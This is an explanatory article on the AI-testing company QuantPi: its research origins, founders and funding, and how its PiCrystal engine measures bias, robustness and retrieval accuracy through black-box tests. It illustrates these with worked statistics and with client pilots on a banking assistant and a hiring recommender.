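# Philipp Adamidis and QuantPi: founding a CISPA spin-off and building a platform for testing AI

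## How QuantPi grew out of research in Saarbrücken and who paid for it

Philipp Adamidis is chief executive of QuantPi, a company in Saarbrücken, Germany, that sells software for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He founded it in 2020 with Antoine Gautier, a mathematician, and Artur Suleymanov. QuantPi is a spin-off of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a public research centre for cybersecurity in the same city. It also has roots in Saarland University. The company works in AI assurance, which means producing evidence, through testing, documentation or audits, that an AI system behaves as its users and regulators require. For example, a bank might test a loan-scoring model before launch and give the results to its auditor.

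Adamidis gave his reasons for the company in January 2022, when it was still small. "You often just don't know exactly what AI has learned," he said. According to Theobald (2022), in *CISPA start-up QuantPi explains how machines think*, he believes that the more complex an algorithm is, the harder it is to trace its decisions back to their causes. A firm that cannot trace a decision may be unable to correct it or defend it to a customer or a court. Adamidis said this "can become a legal and economic risk for companies", and Theobald adds that many companies never turn their AI prototypes into products for this reason, though neither gives figures. Prototypes also fail because of poor data or lack of demand, so it is hard to tell how many have failed because of opacity alone.

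A *black box* is a system that people examine only through its inputs and outputs because its inner workings are secret or too complex to read. The bank's loan model is one if the bank's staff see only the application that goes in and the score that comes out. *Explainability* is how far people can find out which inputs and criteria led to an output, such as whether income or postcode lowered a score. *Bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves different groups, such as giving women lower credit limits than men with the same finances. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs change in realistic ways. If the loan model is robust, an applicant who mistypes her street name still gets the same score.

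A tester can measure bias and robustness by comparing a model's outputs, without knowing how the model works inside. Explaining why a particular applicant got a certain score is harder, and QuantPi started with that problem.

### The founders and Gautier's mathematics

Adamidis had a background in business. His entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists a bachelor's degree in business administration from Saarland University and a post as research assistant at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. He also ran a software start-up, Symplatonix, co-founded another company, Laneflare, and worked for a start-up incubator, IT Inkubator. According to his conference biography from dfv Euro Finance, he started his first business at 16 and holds an MBA, which The Org does not list.

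Adamidis's most relevant earlier job was in Saarland University's technology-transfer office, where he built business relations between research institutions and industry from December 2018 to April 2020. He became chief executive of QuantPi the month he left, and took one researcher's work to market.

That researcher was Gautier. According to Theobald, the three founders built their method on a mathematical theory for modelling complex networks from Gautier's dissertation. The bibliography *Antoine Gautier*, which places him at Saarland University, lists a 2019 thesis that fits this description, with a title about the "Perron-Frobenius theorem for multi-homogeneous mappings".

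The original theorem, from the early twentieth century, concerns matrices (tables of numbers) with only positive entries. When a list of non-negative numbers, not all zero, is multiplied by such a matrix over and over, the proportions within the list settle into the same pattern whatever the starting list. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) turns the list (1, 0) into (1, 2), then (5, 4), then (13, 14). The two entries get closer to equal in proportion, and their sum triples at each step. The final pattern, (1, 1), is the matrix's positive eigenvector, and the factor of 3 is its eigenvalue.

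This is useful for networks because a matrix can record who links to whom. The eigenvector then ranks the members, giving a member a high score if its links lead to other high scorers. Google's original ranking of web pages used a version of this idea.

Many real networks have more than one kind of link, and a single list of scores isn't enough to rank them. In a network of airports, for example, each airline's routes form a separate layer. An airport matters if important airlines connect it to important airports, and an airline matters if it connects important airports. The two lists of scores depend on each other, and the calculation is no longer plain multiplication by a matrix. Gautier co-wrote a 2018 paper on ranking the nodes and layers of such networks, which mathematicians call multiplex networks.

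Gautier, Tudisco and Hein (2018), in *The Perron-Frobenius theorem for multi-homogeneous mappings*, give a general theory for such cases. They study a function *f* that takes several lists, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and returns new versions of all of them. The function is multi-homogeneous if multiplying *x*ⱼ by a positive number *t* multiplies the *i*-th result by *t* raised to a fixed exponent *a*ᵢⱼ. It must also preserve order, so that raising an input never lowers an output. They work out when such a function has a stable positive pattern and when that pattern is the only one. With a single list, their results reduce to the older theorems.

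Three years later, in the talk *Nonlinear Perron-Frobenius theorem*, Gautier (2021) placed the result at the end of a line of work that runs from Perron and Frobenius in 1908 through extensions in 1957 and 2005. The result is a real contribution to mathematics, and the papers appeared in established journals. Its connection to QuantPi's product is much less clear. A theorem about stable patterns is not in itself a method for explaining a model's predictions, and Theobald does not describe how the founders got from one to the other. One possible link among Gautier's publications is a 2016 paper on training a certain class of neural networks with related techniques, but training a network and explaining its output are different problems.

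Suleymanov is the least visible of the three. Theobald credits all three with developing the method but does not describe Suleymanov's training or his share of the work.

### AutoXAI and the help from the incubator

QuantPi's first product was AutoXAI, named with the usual abbreviation for explainable AI. Theobald describes software that analyses and monitors a company's models, whatever learning algorithm it uses, and displays the data and criteria behind a decision. It was partly meant to help staff improve how they process their data by letting them see what drove a prediction.

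In its list of start-ups, CISPA describes QuantPi's technology as software that matches a user's question about an AI system with a suitable algorithm, produces the explanation, and then helps the user understand how the algorithm works and what could go wrong in reading its output. This help is a sensible precaution, since an explanation of a black box is itself an estimate and can mislead. CISPA's description makes the product sound like a guide to a collection of explanation methods, whereas Theobald's article suggests one method with Gautier's theory at its core. The two descriptions may apply to different parts or versions of the product.

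In January 2022 QuantPi had some pilot projects with customers and 12 employees, who worked from a co-working space in Saarbrücken. Lukas Bieringer, then its chief operating officer, hoped that from 2023, "if everything works out", the software would adapt to a customer's models automatically, so that companies could install it without QuantPi's help.

CISPA mainly helped QuantPi get started. Its incubator, which has supported spin-offs since 2019, gave the founders workshops and helped them apply to StartUpSecure, a programme of the German federal research ministry. *StartUpSecure ATHENE* (2024), a brochure from the programme's Darmstadt branch, says the ministry began the programme in 2018 to get research ideas into use faster, and that it works through four incubators, including CISPA's. Projects there run for a year alongside the research centre, according to CISPA's *Green light for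 five more StartUpSecure applications* (2024). Theobald mentions the help with QuantPi's application but no award or sum, so the totals below leave out any money from this programme. Jilles Vreeken, a CISPA professor who works on trustworthy AI, joined the company's advisory board.

CISPA claims a larger role. When QuantPi raised money in 2022, Maximilian Wolf, who headed the centre's start-up work, said the team had turned fundamental research at CISPA into a product (Müller, 2022, *Successful funding round for QuantPi*). But Theobald's article on CISPA's own site identifies only one piece of research, Gautier's dissertation, and that seems to have come from Saarland University. Gautier was affiliated with the university, and its machine-learning site hosts related work by him and his co-author Matthias Hein (Gautier and Hein, *Power method for the maximal -singular value of non-negative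 tensors*). The theory also had European funding, as Gautier, Tudisco and Hein (2017) thank the European Research Council for a starting grant in an earlier version of their paper.

It is fairest to credit Saarland University with the known mathematics, CISPA with the incubation and an expert adviser, and Adamidis, whose degree and transfer-office job were also at the university, with the commercial leadership. EU-Startups, a news site for young companies, calls QuantPi a spin-off of both institutions, which fits the evidence better than naming CISPA alone. According to the same article, "about 7 years of research" preceded the founding. The work would then have begun in about 2013, two years before the first paper in Gautier's bibliography, which is plausible for a doctoral project but can't be checked from the publications.

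### The money

QuantPi has announced €5 million in outside funding, half of it from private investors and half from the European Union.

QuantPi's private funding came in October 2022, when Capnamic, a German venture capital firm, led a €2.5 million round. First Momentum Ventures also invested, as did several business angels (individuals who invest their own money), including Mirko Novakovic, founder and former chief executive of the software company Instana, and Ash Fontana, author of a book on AI businesses. Müller reports that QuantPi planned to hire, bring its platform to market and develop uses in finance, autonomous driving and health.

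By then QuantPi had widened its pitch to a "Responsible AI platform" for finding and reducing legal, commercial and reputational risks. In *QuantPi raises 2.5 million euros* (Gerhardt, 2022), Adamidis points to chatbots that wrote racist tweets and autopilots that caused accidents. Anyone can see these failures of behaviour from outside, and a company could want protection from them without caring much about how a model reaches its predictions. QuantPi's later testing engine, PiCrystal, is part of this broader plan.

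The articles by Müller, Gerhardt and EU-Startups all call the €2.5 million round "pre-seed", but the web address of Müller's article contains "seed-round". Pre-seed usually means the first outside investment, before a company has steady sales, and seed means the next one. Neither term has a fixed legal meaning, and here both refer to the same round.

The second sum is a grant from the European Innovation Council (EIC), the EU's funding body for young technology companies. QuantPi applied in the round that closed in June 2023. The EIC received 648 full proposals, had juries of investors and entrepreneurs interview 140 of the applicants, and chose 47, or about 7 percent (European Innovation Council, 2023). The juries also approved of 91 other proposals that got no money, so the 7 percent partly reflects the size of the budget. CISPA announced QuantPi's €2.5 million grant, the largest the scheme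 offers, on 6 February 2024.

According to *EU investment boosts QuantPi's mission for trustworthy AI technology* (Müller, 2024), the funding was meant to extend QuantPi's existing testing technology into an automated risk management platform for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Companies could use it to check systems they made and to automate risk assessments of systems they were considering buying. According to the project description in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, the platform would be the first of its kind and would check systems against more than 100 standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act. The description puts the AI market at €187.1 billion and the market for AI risk management and governance, where QuantPi operates, at €220 million, about 0.1% of that. Since the description reads like a funding application, the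 award is good evidence that a jury found the plan convincing, but weak evidence of how well the software worked.

Capnamic and the other 2022 investors bought shares in QuantPi, so they gain if its value rises and may lose everything they invested if it fails. A grant pays for an agreed project and doesn't change who owns the company. The European Innovation Council (EIC) can provide both, and it offered most of the winners in QuantPi's round "blended finance", a grant together with an investment of between €0.5 million and €15 million or more. QuantPi was one of five companies out of 47 that the EIC listed as "Grant Only", without giving a reason. CORDIS still files the project under "Blended Finance" because that is the name of the funding scheme, which could wrongly suggest that the EU owns a stake.

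The difference also explains why some databases show half the money. Tech.eu's *QuantPi* gives a total of €2.5 million from one round, and ZoomInfo's *How Much Did QuantPi Raise?* has the same figure in dollars. Both count the 2022 investment and leave out the grant, which was not a sale of shares. The two sums are identical, so they are easy to mistake for one payment.

No later funding round has come to light. Tech.eu lists the October 2022 round as the company's only one and labels QuantPi "dormant", which here refers to the time since it last raised capital, not whether it is trading. The database is not fully reliable, since it wrongly places the company in Berlin. Investors can put in more money without announcing it, and QuantPi may have been funded partly by customers' fees.

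## How QuantPi's software tests a system it cannot see inside

During the first year of its EU grant, from February 2024 to January 2025, QuantPi worked on PiCrystal, the testing engine at the core of its platform. PiCrystal treats an AI system as a black box. It sends inputs to the system, collects the outputs and calculates scores from them. A bank could therefore use it on a model rented from a supplier as well as on one its own staff built.

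The idea of testing a model using only its inputs and outputs is older than PiCrystal's present form. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (2021) presents one such tool, AITEST. A black-box method works on many types of model, but a tester who can look inside has more information and may find faults more effectively.

### How PiCrystal builds a test

The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organisation for AI testing, gives the clearest public description of the procedure in a 2025 case study of a trial with the financial software company Unique.

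A tester starts by specifying the format of the system's inputs and outputs, which QuantPi calls its signature. If a bank's model reads a loan application written in ordinary sentences and returns "accept" or "refuse", its signature is text in and one of two words out. The tester also needs a dataset of past applications and, for most measurements, the correct answer, or label, for each one.

Next, the tester chooses embedders, perturbers and metrics. An *embedder* extracts a property from each item, such as an application's length or the applicant's age group, so the tester can split the results by that property. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually means a function that turns text or images into lists of numbers. A *perturber* alters the input in a controlled way, such as by swapping letters to imitate typing errors. A *metric* takes the model and a dataset and returns a number,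 such as the share of correct answers.

PiCrystal combines these functions into scenarios. One scenario might be the loan model's accuracy on applications from people under 30, with typos added. Six metrics, two versions of the text (clean and with typos) and three sets of applicants (everyone, younger and older) already give 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 scores. The software then queries the model, and the tester reads the scores by group and condition. QuantPi says customers can do all this on their own premises without giving it their data. It makes this claim in *QuantPi Platform for AI Risk Management*, an entry in an OECD catalogue of tools that the OECD does not vet.

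The scenarios don't refer to the inside of the loan model, so the bank can also run them on a competitor's model, or on next year's applications, as long as the format is the same. This makes comparisons fairer, because every model gets the same questions, and makes tests easy to repeat. Tests often need repeating because, according to CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI*, a model update, a revised prompt or a change in the data that feeds a system can invalidate earlier results.

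A test can still be meaningless when the formats match. For example, a fraud filter might also read loan applications and return "accept" or "refuse", but labels that record who repaid a loan would be the wrong ones to test it against.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a computer company that works with QuantPi, says the platform is designed for any AI system, whatever its data type or architecture. That is plausible for the part of the software that combines functions and collects answers, but the AI Verify Foundation notes that embedders and perturbers are specific to each use. If the bank switched from typed text to scanned forms, it would need new ones, such as a perturber that blurs an image.

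Embedders and perturbers can be AI models. The chip maker NVIDIA uses QuantPi's tools this way, as Simkin, Pope and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025). They write that benchmarks usually produce overall scores, which don't reliably show where a model is weak. NVIDIA therefore uses some models to label the test data and others to add noise to it. This is evidence that a technically strong company chose the approach, but the passage on QuantPi contains no test results.

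### An example with two groups

QuantPi's definitions translate into simple formulas. Call the loan model *f*, the dataset *D* and the metric *m*. The model's score is then *m*(*f*, *D*). If an embedder divides the applications into groups A and B, their scores are *m*(*f*, *D*ᴀ) and *m*(*f*, *D*ʙ), and the bias gap is the difference between them:

*m*(*f*, *D*ᴀ) − *m*(*f*, *D*ʙ)

A perturber *p* turns the dataset into an altered version, *p*(*D*). The robustness loss is the fall in the score:

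*m*(*f*, *D*) − *m*(*f*, *p*(*D*))

The tester can calculate this loss for one group by using *D*ᴀ or *D*ʙ in place of *D*. The tester keeps the labels the same, assuming that a typo doesn't change the right answer. A perturber that turned an income of 30,000 into 80,000 would break that assumption.

Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two groups, and measures accuracy, the share of decisions that match the labels.

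| | Clean text | With typos | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| Group B | 86% | 74% | 12 points |
| Everyone | 90% | 83% | 7 points |
| Bias gap (A − B) | 8 points | 18 points | |

Typos cause 60 extra errors among the 500 applications from group B but only 10 in group A, so the bias gap grows from 8 points to 18. The averages show only that typos lower the model's accuracy by 7 points. A bank that measured bias only on clean text, and robustness only on the whole dataset, would miss the wider gap. Lukas Bieringer, by then QuantPi's head of policy and grants, told CORDIS that the first problem to appear in tests is typically "inconsistent or unstable behaviour under realistic variation of inputs".

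The scores are also estimates. With 500 applications per group, the 8-point gap on clean text has a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in the choice of applications) of about 4 points either side. With 50 per group, it would be about 12 points either side, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Each extra embedder makes the groups smaller and adds comparisons. If a tester compares many pairs of groups that are really equal, about one pair in 20 will appear to differ at this level of confidence.

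The bank cares more about future applicants than about the 1,000 in its dataset, and this adds uncertainty. When NIST, the US standards institute, compared language models on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, its confidence intervals were wider for estimates that generalised beyond the benchmark than for estimates of accuracy on the benchmark itself.

Mistakes by an embedder also distort the results. Suppose the bank doesn't know who belongs to which group and has an AI model guess. If the guesses put a random tenth of each group into the other, each group's score partly reflects the other's. The measured gap with typos then falls from 18 points to 14.4, which makes the loan model look fairer than it is.

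### How it could be five times faster

QuantPi claims that PiCrystal delivers results more than five times faster than assessing each risk individually. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the public summary of the grant's first year, includes this claim and attributes the speed to minimizing queries and avoiding redundant calculations, but gives no timings.

In the loan example, such a saving could come from reusing the model's answers. Each metric needs 2,000 answers, one for each clean application and one for each application with typos. If the bank queried the model separately for each of six metrics, it would need 12,000 answers, instead of the 2,000 it needs when all six share one stored set. The saving matters most for large language models, where every answer takes time and costs money.

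Sharing answers cuts the number of queries to a sixth, but the total time falls by less because each metric must still be calculated. If one full round of 2,000 queries takes time *q* and calculating one metric from the answers takes time *c*, six separate tests take 6(*q* + *c*), while six tests with shared answers take *q* + 6*c*. Sharing is more than five times faster only if *q* is more than 24 times *c*. That is realistic for accuracy, which a computer can calculate almost instantly. It is much less likely for a metric that uses another language model to check each answer, as one metric in the Unique trial did.

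This arithmetic makes QuantPi's claim plausible but doesn't verify it, because the actual saving depends on which tests the company timed and what it compared them with. Any competent programmer can store a model's answers and reuse them, so QuantPi would have no advantage here over a competitor that already does. Some tests also need several answers to the same question, such as those that check whether a chatbot replies consistently.

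QuantPi may reduce the number of queries in other ways, such as by testing fewer items. But halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many items, so a test that is faster because it uses fewer items may also be less certain.

### From explaining decisions to testing behaviour

None of these scores explains why the model refused a particular applicant, which was the kind of question QuantPi's first product, AutoXAI, addressed.

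A black-box explanation method also alters inputs and compares outputs, but usually around a single case. LIME, for example, creates many variations of one application, collects the model's scores and fits a simple formula that approximates how the model scores similar applications. If small changes in income affect the score much more than changes in postcode, income gets the larger weight.

SHAP, another common method, divides the score among the inputs. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant 50 points. One applicant's high income alone would raise this to 60, her long employment alone to 70, and the two together to 90. Income adds 10 points if counted first and 20 if counted second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 15. Employment gets 25, the average of 20 and 30. The two credits add up to the full 40-point difference between her score and the typical applicant's.

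In the TWIML AI podcast episode *AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making with Hima Lakkaraju*, Lakkaraju, a Harvard professor, discusses the unreliability of LIME and SHAP and ways to attack such methods. One weakness is that the altered inputs may be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model's score for such a person is weak evidence of how it scores real applicants.

PiCrystal began as a tool for this kind of explanation. In an undated profile, Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, describes a technology that splits many explanation algorithms into "building blocks" and reassembles them into new algorithms for particular tasks. LIME and SHAP, for instance, both alter inputs and summarise the results, so a developer could in principle combine one method's way of altering inputs with the other's way of summarising results. The profile doesn't list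 QuantPi's actual blocks, but its description fits CISPA's account of a collection of explanation methods better than Theobald's account of a single method.

By 2025 the name PiCrystal referred to a different kind of tool. The AI Verify Foundation's case study defines the tool's metrics as measures of "model performance, robustness or fairness". This definition omits explainability, although the same document lists it among the things QuantPi evaluates. The summary of the EU project also lists explainability among the risks clients could assess. In the OECD entry, explainability appears only as a tag, and the word "explainable" describes QuantPi's test results, not the AI system under test.

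None of these sources names a metric for explainability or describes how PiCrystal would calculate one. QuantPi could, for example, remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, but there is no evidence that it does. The sources also don't show whether the old building blocks, or Gautier's mathematics, are still part of the product.

A company has good reasons to make this change. Customers can compare the accuracy of two models far more easily than two sets of explanations. A chatbot's answer is also much harder to explain with these methods than a loan score, because it is a text and not a single number that SHAP can divide among the inputs. QuantPi may not have had to start again, since robustness tests also work by altering an input and comparing the outputs.

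### What testing from the outside can miss

A black-box test covers only the scenarios that someone chose. If the bank tests typos but not dialect, the scores don't measure how well the model handles applicants who write in dialect. Testing can also miss rare failures. If the model makes no serious errors on 1,000 applications, then at 95% confidence its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million applications. This assumes that the test applications resemble real ones.

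AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, make this problem worse. If an agent needs ten steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes only about 82% of its tasks without an error, assuming errors are independent. A test of the final output wouldn't show which step went wrong. According to the programme for *Safe by Design*, a Merantix AI Campus event with HPE and NVIDIA, QuantPi tests the components as well as the whole system and reports confidence intervals. Each component is still a black box, though a smaller one, and the tester needs access to the points where the components connect, which a supplier may refuse to give.

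The AI Verify Foundation points out that regulation can prevent companies from collecting information such as ethnicity. Without that data, a tester can't split the results of a bias test by ethnic group. The tester could use an embedder to guess ethnicity from names, but it would mislabel some people, and such mistakes shrink the measured gap.

The bank also has to decide what it means by fairness. In another invented example, 300 of the 500 applicants in group A would repay a loan, as would 200 of the 500 in group B. A model that approves exactly these people makes no errors in either group, so a metric that compares error rates shows no bias. But the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so a metric that compares approval rates shows a gap of 20 points. To approve half of each group, the bank would have to refuse 50 people in group A who would repay and lend to 50 in group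 B who wouldn't. PiCrystal could calculate both metrics, but as the CORDIS article acknowledges, people still have to choose a definition of fairness and decide how large a gap to accept.

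## What happened when the tests were run on clients' systems

QuantPi's best-documented test of a client's system was of an assistant that Unique, a Swiss software company, had built for banks. The test ran between February and May 2025 as part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, organised the pilot. The pilot's rules, set out in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, required each application to be in use or being prepared for use, and required an outside tester to examine the whole application, not just its language model.

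### How Unique's assistant answers a question

Unique's Investment Research Assistant is for relationship managers, the bank employees who advise individual clients. A manager can ask in ordinary language for stocks with, say, a buy signal and a good sustainability rating. The assistant finds the matching stocks and loads their fact sheets into a language model, which extracts reasons for buying each one. The assistant then drafts an email to the client and attaches the fact sheets. Unique uses language models from suppliers such as Microsoft and Google and doesn't train its own.

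The assistant relies on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which doesn't include a bank's private documents. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents, usually cut into short chunks, for text relevant to the question. It then passes the best chunks to the language model, which writes an answer from them. LatticeFlow AI's *Unique AI Investment Insights Agent* (2026), a later assessment of the same product by another testing company, includes an example. A user asks which of the available funds include stock in Oklo. The assistant names a uranium and nuclear fund, adds that Oklo makes up 6.35% of the fund's net assets, and links to its fact sheet.

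The search in such a system may miss the right fact sheet, or the model may misreport a sheet that the search found. QuantPi and Unique therefore tested the document search separately as well as the assistant as a whole.

### Which risks they tested

The partners listed many more risks than they tested. The assistant might recommend cryptocurrency to a client who isn't allowed to trade it, or break consumer-protection rules in some other way. It might overemphasise an irrelevant market, give worse advice to under-represented groups, or draw lessons only from companies that survived. It might explain its recommendations poorly, reveal too much about a client, or lose clients money. An adviser could also misuse it to generate self-serving advice.

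QuantPi's metrics didn't measure any of these directly. They measured whether answers were accurate and stuck to the retrieved documents, and whether the search found the right text. QuantPi split the results by features such as query length, question type and subject area, and added typos to test robustness. The split by subject area might reveal some favouritism towards certain markets, but it doesn't test how the assistant treats different clients.

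Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, a page in the company's product documentation, lists policy breaches and oversharing of client data among the priority risks. But the measurements it reports cover only the search and the accuracy and grounding of the answers. The pilot therefore isn't evidence that the assistant obeys a bank's rules on restricted products.

### How the five metrics work

QuantPi used two metrics for the assistant's answers. The first, *cosine similarity*, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, which the testers take as correct. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity of lists *a* and *b* is

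cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of *a*'s squared entries. For the short lists (4, 3) and (3, 4), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (4, 3) and (0, 5) it is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6.

QuantPi calculated the share of answers with a similarity score above 0.4 and the share above 0.8. Similarity is a poor way to catch wrong figures. "Microsoft's return on equity was 38.8%" and "Microsoft's return on equity was 28.8%" are nearly the same sentence, so they would probably get a high score, but an adviser who relied on the wrong one could mislead a client.

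*Faithfulness* is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports. For example, the assistant might make three claims: that Microsoft's return on equity is 38.8%, that the engineering company ABB's is 28.6%, and that Microsoft's is higher. If the retrieved text contains only the Microsoft figure, the answer scores 0.33. A language model splits the texts into claims and compares them, so the score depends on how well it does this. Unique had its own specialists check the automated scores. A faithful answer can still be wrong, because the assistant can repeat an old figure from an out-of-date fact sheet and score 1.

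The other three metrics apply to the document search, which returned ten chunks for each query. *Word overlap rate* is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in a retrieved chunk, and QuantPi used the chunk with the highest share. For example, the reference answer "Oklo accounts for 6.35% of net assets" has seven words. The chunk "Oklo Inc: 6.35% of net assets" contains five of them, so it scores 0.71. The chunk "Cash accounts for 2% of net assets" also scores 0.71, even though it is useless for answering the question.

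*Mean reciprocal rank* measures how near the top a search puts the first relevant chunk. A query scores 1 if that chunk is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. *Lenient retrieval accuracy* gives a query 1 if a relevant chunk appears anywhere in the results and 0 otherwise. Suppose that for four queries the first relevant chunk comes first, second, fourth and not at all. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.44, and the lenient accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75. Lenient accuracy matters more if the language model makes good use of all ten chunks, and mean reciprocal rank matters more if it relies mostly on the top ones.

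After the test, the partners judged word overlap the most relevant of the three search metrics. They reasoned that the test data was synthetic and might be poor, so a metric that didn't need an exact match was safer. This reason is sensible, but choosing a metric after seeing the results is risky because people tend to prefer the one that makes their system look good. The case study is also inconsistent about the data, since elsewhere it describes the samples as real, anonymised data from Unique plus altered versions. Perhaps the documents were real and the questions about them were synthetic.

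### What the pilot cost and what it found

The test used about 100 samples from Unique and 100 altered ones from QuantPi. Unique's engineers spent 12 hours connecting the systems and preparing data, and its subject experts spent 4 hours reviewing answers and writing reference ones. QuantPi's team spent 60 hours on set-up, testing and analysis. The direct cost of running the models was $3.60.

Even if the fivefold speed QuantPi claims came with an equal saving on model queries, the model bill without PiCrystal would have been only $18, less than an engineer earns in an hour. Staff time was the main expense, but the case study doesn't break down QuantPi's 60 hours, so it is unclear how much of the work the software automated. A second test of the same assistant would probably take less time, since the connection and the reference answers would already exist.

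Neither company has published any scores. A Unique blog post has a section headed "The Results: How we successfully manage risks for Investment Insights Agent", but it contains no measurements and mostly discusses the limits of the test. According to the product documentation, the pilot showed where the quality of the search affected the quality of the answers, and Unique changed its search and its prompts as a result. Without scores from before and after the changes, outsiders can't tell how much the assistant improved.

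The partners are more open about the difficulties. They found test data the hardest thing to get, and they lacked data on sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. Time, budget and the protection of intellectual property limited QuantPi's access to the assistant's internal parts. The partners also had no baseline, so they couldn't tell whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad.

Another pair in the pilot did set standards for judging its results. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes a test of a hiring tool. The testers also had GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, score the candidates' answers, and compared its scores with the tool's. For bias they used the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool passes 40% of men, it should pass at least 32% of women. Unique and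 QuantPi could have found a baseline in a similar way, by running the assistant on a different language model and asking it the same questions. They planned to do this with models from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, but left it for after the pilot. They also postponed tests of long conversations and of attempts to manipulate the assistant.

In February 2026, LatticeFlow AI assessed the assistant against guidance from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. It gave the assistant the status "comply", meaning that a bank using it can meet the guidance, for all four risks it considered: poor testing, poor monitoring, lack of explainability and lack of reproducibility. LatticeFlow AI published no scores either, and left each bank to set its own thresholds and test the assistant on its own data.

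### How much 100 samples can show

The partners also admit that their results had low statistical significance. If a share *p* of *n* independent samples pass a test, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 80 of Unique's 100 samples had passed, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 points, so the assistant's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A bank might accept a tool that fails about one time in eight but reject one that fails more than one time in four.

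The margin of error is wider for subgroups. If the 100 samples covered five subject areas equally, each area would have 20, and a pass rate of 80% would have a margin of about 18 points. The margin for the difference between two such areas would be about 25 points. QuantPi split its results by query length, question type, subject area and complexity, so only very large differences within these splits could have been distinguished from chance. A tester would need about 1,500 samples to get the margin for a single pass rate down to 2 points.

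The 100 altered samples don't solve this problem. Suppose each is a copy of an original question with typos added. If the search can't find the right fact sheet for the original, it will probably fail on the copy too, so the second failure adds little information about how the assistant handles other questions. A tester who treated all 200 samples as independent would calculate a margin of error of 5.5 points, when the true margin could be close to 8.

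The copies help measure the effect of typos because the tester can compare each question with its own altered version. Suppose the assistant passes 80 of the original questions and 70 of the copies. If these were two unrelated sets of 100 questions, the 10-point drop would have a margin of error of about 12 points and could be due to chance. With pairs, the tester can look at the questions whose result changed. If 12 went from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass, the margin shrinks to about 7 points, and the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The pilot was therefore better suited to testing whether typos hurt the assistant than to measuring how good it was.

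### The test of Stepstone's candidate recommender

QuantPi also tested an AI system for Stepstone, a recruiting platform, in a project with TÜV AI.Lab. Five of the German TÜV inspection companies founded the lab in October 2023 to develop ways of testing AI, according to EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*. The system QuantPi tested was a candidate recommender built on a large language model. Such tools suggest or rank candidates for a job, so bias can keep people from getting interviews.

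CORDIS devotes only two sentences to the test. It calls the project a "proof-of-value case", which usually means a trial that lets a possible customer see what a product can do. It doesn't describe the data, name the groups QuantPi compared, give any scores or state whether the recommender was biased. The three partners also produced a white paper, "Bias in HR", which HPE lists among materials on QuantPi. The only lesson in CORDIS's summary is that a tester of hiring systems needs datasets large and representative enough for *intersectional testing*. This may mean that the data in the Stepstone project fell short, though the summary doesn't say so.

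Intersectional testing compares groups that share several characteristics, such as women over 40, as well as women as a whole and people over 40 as a whole. In this invented example, a recommender considers 100 people in each of four groups and recommends the following shares:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Women | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% |

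Tests by sex alone and by age alone show no gap. But younger women and older men are recommended at 60% of the rate for older women and younger men, well below the four-fifths threshold.

VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that models scoring job candidates, including OpenAI's early GPT-3.5 Turbo, had consistent intersectional biases that differed markedly from those earlier studies had found in human recruiters.

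Averages can also hide other kinds of differences. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of the hiring platform pymetrics. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities because they looked at results in aggregate. The researchers looked at individual positions and calculated that about 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if Asian candidates had been selected at the rate of each position's most-selected group. According to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, about one position in ten fell below the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants, and those positions affected 26% of Black candidates. The researchers had millions of applications, far more than most companies could give a tester.

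Testing combinations of traits requires much more data because the number of groups multiplies. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. With 1,000 candidates, the average combination has 25 people, and a recommendation rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 370 people in every combination, or nearly 15,000 in total if all were the same size. In practice the sizes differ, and if one combination makes up 1% of candidates, a tester would need a random sample of about 37,000 to expect 370 people from it.

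Test data should be representative as well as large, according to CORDIS's summary. If most of the older women in a dataset applied for nursing jobs, a tester could mistake a difference between occupations for a difference between groups. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* reports a similar problem in an EU project that examined a recommender at the staffing company Adecco, where the recruitment data was demographically unbalanced.

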